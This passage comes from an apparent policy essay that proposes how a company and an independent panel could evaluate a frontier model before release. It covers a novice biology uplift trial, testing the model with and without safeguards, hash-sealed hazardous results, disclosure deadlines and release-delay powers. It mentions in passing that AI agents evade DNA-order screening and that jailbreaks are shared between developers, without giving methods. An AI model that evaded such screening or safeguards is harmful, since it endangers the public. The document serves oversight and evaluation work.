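Laboratory work gave a very different result. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory. They worked alone on tasks that resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the virus they tried to produce was harmless. Half had only the internet, and half also had leading AI models without safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without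 it.

The AI group did do better on some parts of the work. For example, 69 per cent of them successfully grew cells, against 55 per cent of the others. But the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Whether those models would have met the company's capability claim depends on the limit it set. The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times that of the other group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This rules out a fivefold increase, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of a worrying effect, but not a doubling. Anyone who chose the limit after seeing the data could therefore have made the models pass or fail. To rule out a doubling reliably when only about 6 per cent of people finish, a trial would need roughly 1,400 novices, about nine times as many as this one had.

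The company should report the difference as well as the ratio, because a ratio can be misleading by itself. A rise from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent is fivefold but adds only four capable people per thousand, while a doubling from 30 to 60 per cent adds 300.

The models in the laboratory trial are now more than a year old. A test of novices' manual skills may also become less relevant, because someone who can send instructions to an automated laboratory needs less manual skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that AI agents have beaten the median expert at designing DNA fragments, evading the screening of DNA orders and automating laboratory work. If different proxies for the same danger produce results that differ as much as these did, the panel should not base its verdict on any one of them.

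### Step 3: give the capability tests to a panel that explains itself

The panel's members have security clearances and run the tests that would be dangerous to publish. They need the model both with and without safeguards, and should not assume that it is more capable without them. McCaslin and colleagues cite two chemical and biological tests in which an OpenAI model scored higher with its safeguards on.

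The Skipjack panel published its verdict but not enough for outsiders to check it. The cryptographers' group CIRG set a better example with its assessment of Anthropic's lattice results, which explained its methods and gave the date on which several members received the results. It also lists its members by name. The company's panel cannot release its dangerous test questions, but it can publish the same sort of information about its own work:

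- which versions of the model it tested, for how long and with what computing budget
- what it asked for and did not get
- who paid for the work
- how long members had to consider the results, and where they disagreed.

Under STREAM, a developer that leaves hazardous details out of its report gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes that body's statement about them in the report. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that such institutes could also review and register test plans confidentially before anyone collects data. NIST has begun to run some closed tests itself. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a programme that tests models on unseen data in an isolated environment, though it starts with image analysis.

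With only three weeks for testing, the panel could easily end up reviewing the company's tests instead of designing its own. Readers can suspect this if the panel's statement describes few tests that it designed. The panel might also underestimate the model by using unsuitable prompts or stopping too soon, so it should report scores at several computing budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the panel has not found the model's limit.

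### Step 4: seal the hazardous results

Suppose the panel finds that the model gives correct help with a difficult step in making a pathogen. It puts the details in a sealed report, and uses a hash to let outsiders check later that nobody has altered it:

1. The panel finishes the report, *R*, and chooses a random 256-bit number called a salt, *s*.
2. It calculates *h* = SHA3-256(*s* followed by *R*). The result is 256 bits long, or 64 characters in hexadecimal.
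3. It publishes *h* the same day, in several places that neither the panel nor the company can edit.
4. When the seal ends, it releases *s* and *R*. Anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the result with *h*.

If anyone has changed even a comma, the hashes will not match. A dishonest panel could cheat only by preparing two reports with the same hash before publishing *h*, which would take about 2^128 operations. An outsider would need about 2^256 operations to substitute a different report later.

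The salt prevents anyone from guessing the report from its hash. If the report contained only a pass-or-fail verdict and a whole-number score from 0 to 100, there would be only 202 possible reports. Without a salt, anyone could hash all of them and see which one matched.

A matching hash proves that the report existed when the panel published *h* and has not changed since. It does not prove that the report was true, that it covered all the tests or that the panel ran them well. The panel could seal two contradictory reports and later open the more convenient one. To prevent this, the panel should number every hash in a public list and eventually account for each.

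Anthropic already keeps such a list for flaws that its models find in other people's software. The list had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each entry is a SHA-3 hash of a file describing the flaw, and that Anthropic never removes a hash, even if it withdraws the finding. The file contains a separate hash of the program that demonstrates the attack, so Anthropic can release the description without the program. The panel could likewise hash the model's answers separately, so that it can release its score while keeping the answers sealed.

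The panel should not date its entries the way Anthropic does. Anthropic's "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or first listed the hash. Outsiders can rely only on the date they could first see the hash.

### How long the seal should last

Coordinated disclosure of software flaws usually comes with a deadline. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out terms that apply from January 2027, when its usual deadline falls from 90 days to 30 or 45. The company in this example could use most of the same terms for jailbreaks, but needs a different rule for hazards that nobody can repair:

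| Situation | Anthropic's terms for software | Terms in this design |
|---|---|---|
| **Repair possible** | Publish after 30 days if the flaw is serious, 45 if not, or when a repair appears | The same |
| **Repair nearly ready** | Up to 14 more days on request | The same |
| **Attackers already using the flaw** | 7 days, with up to 7 more | The same |
| **Repair available** | Full technical details usually 30 days later | The same |
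| **No repair possible** | No specific rule | Review after 90 days, then at least every 180 |

A publication deadline works for software because it pushes the maintainer to fix the flaw. A deadline would not make a pathogen recipe any safer, so this design instead requires the panel to announce a decision on the review date. The panel must say whether it will unseal the report, unseal part of it or keep it sealed until another fixed date, and give its reasons.

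The company should also warn its competitors about jailbreaks, because the same attack often works on several models. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, an early proposal, called for developers to tell each other about significant risks and remedies. Confidentiality terms can prevent such sharing. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic at first required the organisations testing software with Mythos Preview to keep their findings inside the programme, then relaxed the rule in May 2026.

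The likely failure is that the review date passes and nothing happens. Anthropic's list had this problem soon after its launch. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* counted ten findings still sealed after the 90-day deadline and 168 more that would reach it within a month. This count was possible only because the list was public, which is a good reason to publish the review dates along with the hashes.

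### Step 5: name who can delay the release

A candidate in a NIST competition becomes a standard only if NIST approves it, whereas a company can release a model unless somebody stops it. Companies sometimes hold back their own models. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for public release and gave about 50 organisations access to it, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). But a company in that position could also choose to release the model.

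In this design, the company's head of safety and the chair of the panel can each delay the release by 14 days at a time if they publish their reasons. The company gives the chair this power by contract. Its board can overrule either of them, but must do so publicly and respond to the published reasons. If the company patches a jailbreak during the contest, a delay also gives testers time to attack the patched version.

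Commercial pressure could make these powers meaningless. One sign would be the company announcing a firm release date before the tests end. Another would be the decision makers having almost no time with the results. McCaslin and colleagues note that safety teams have sometimes had only hours or days before a release. This design gives the decision makers only a few days, so it would be worrying if they never used their power to delay.

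### Thirty days against 1,790

NIST took about 1,790 days from announcing the AES competition to publishing the standard, roughly 60 times as long as the company has. If automated attackers worked 60 times as fast as people, could that make up for the shorter time?

Models might be able to do the search itself, as Mythos Preview's 60-hour attack on HAWK suggests, but people still have to check what they find. Of the 37,966 possible software flaws on Anthropic's list in November, outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376, or 17 per cent, and Anthropic says human review is what limits the pace. Repairs also take time. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to software maintainers and knew of repairs for 629.

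Laboratory trials are even harder to speed up, because a better model doesn't make cells grow faster. The trial by Hong and colleagues took almost twice as long as the company's 30-day window, and its results appeared about six months after it ended. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using earlier trials to estimate a new model's effect from its benchmark scores, and running new trials only as spot checks or when the estimate is worrying. These estimates would help testers decide which models need a trial most urgently. They are less reliable as a substitute for trials, because benchmarks and laboratory results have disagreed sharply and a new model may score higher than any model in the earlier trials.

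Testing can also continue after release. If the company replaced its model after 75 days, testers would have 105 days in total, about a seventeenth of the time NIST spent on AES. Seventy-five days is the gap between OpenAI's safety reports on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some evidence would carry over to the next model if the safeguards stayed the same.

Testing after release works reasonably well for the safeguards of a hosted model, because the company can update its filters or withdraw the model. But the company can't undo dangerous help that someone has already received. A limited release, like that of Mythos Preview, gives testers more time and exposes fewer people to the risk.

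The company can gain time by starting before the 30 days begin. Between releases, it can clear the panel's members, check the dye questions against the pathogen questions and run laboratory trials on its previous model. That leaves the 30 days for work that needs the new model.
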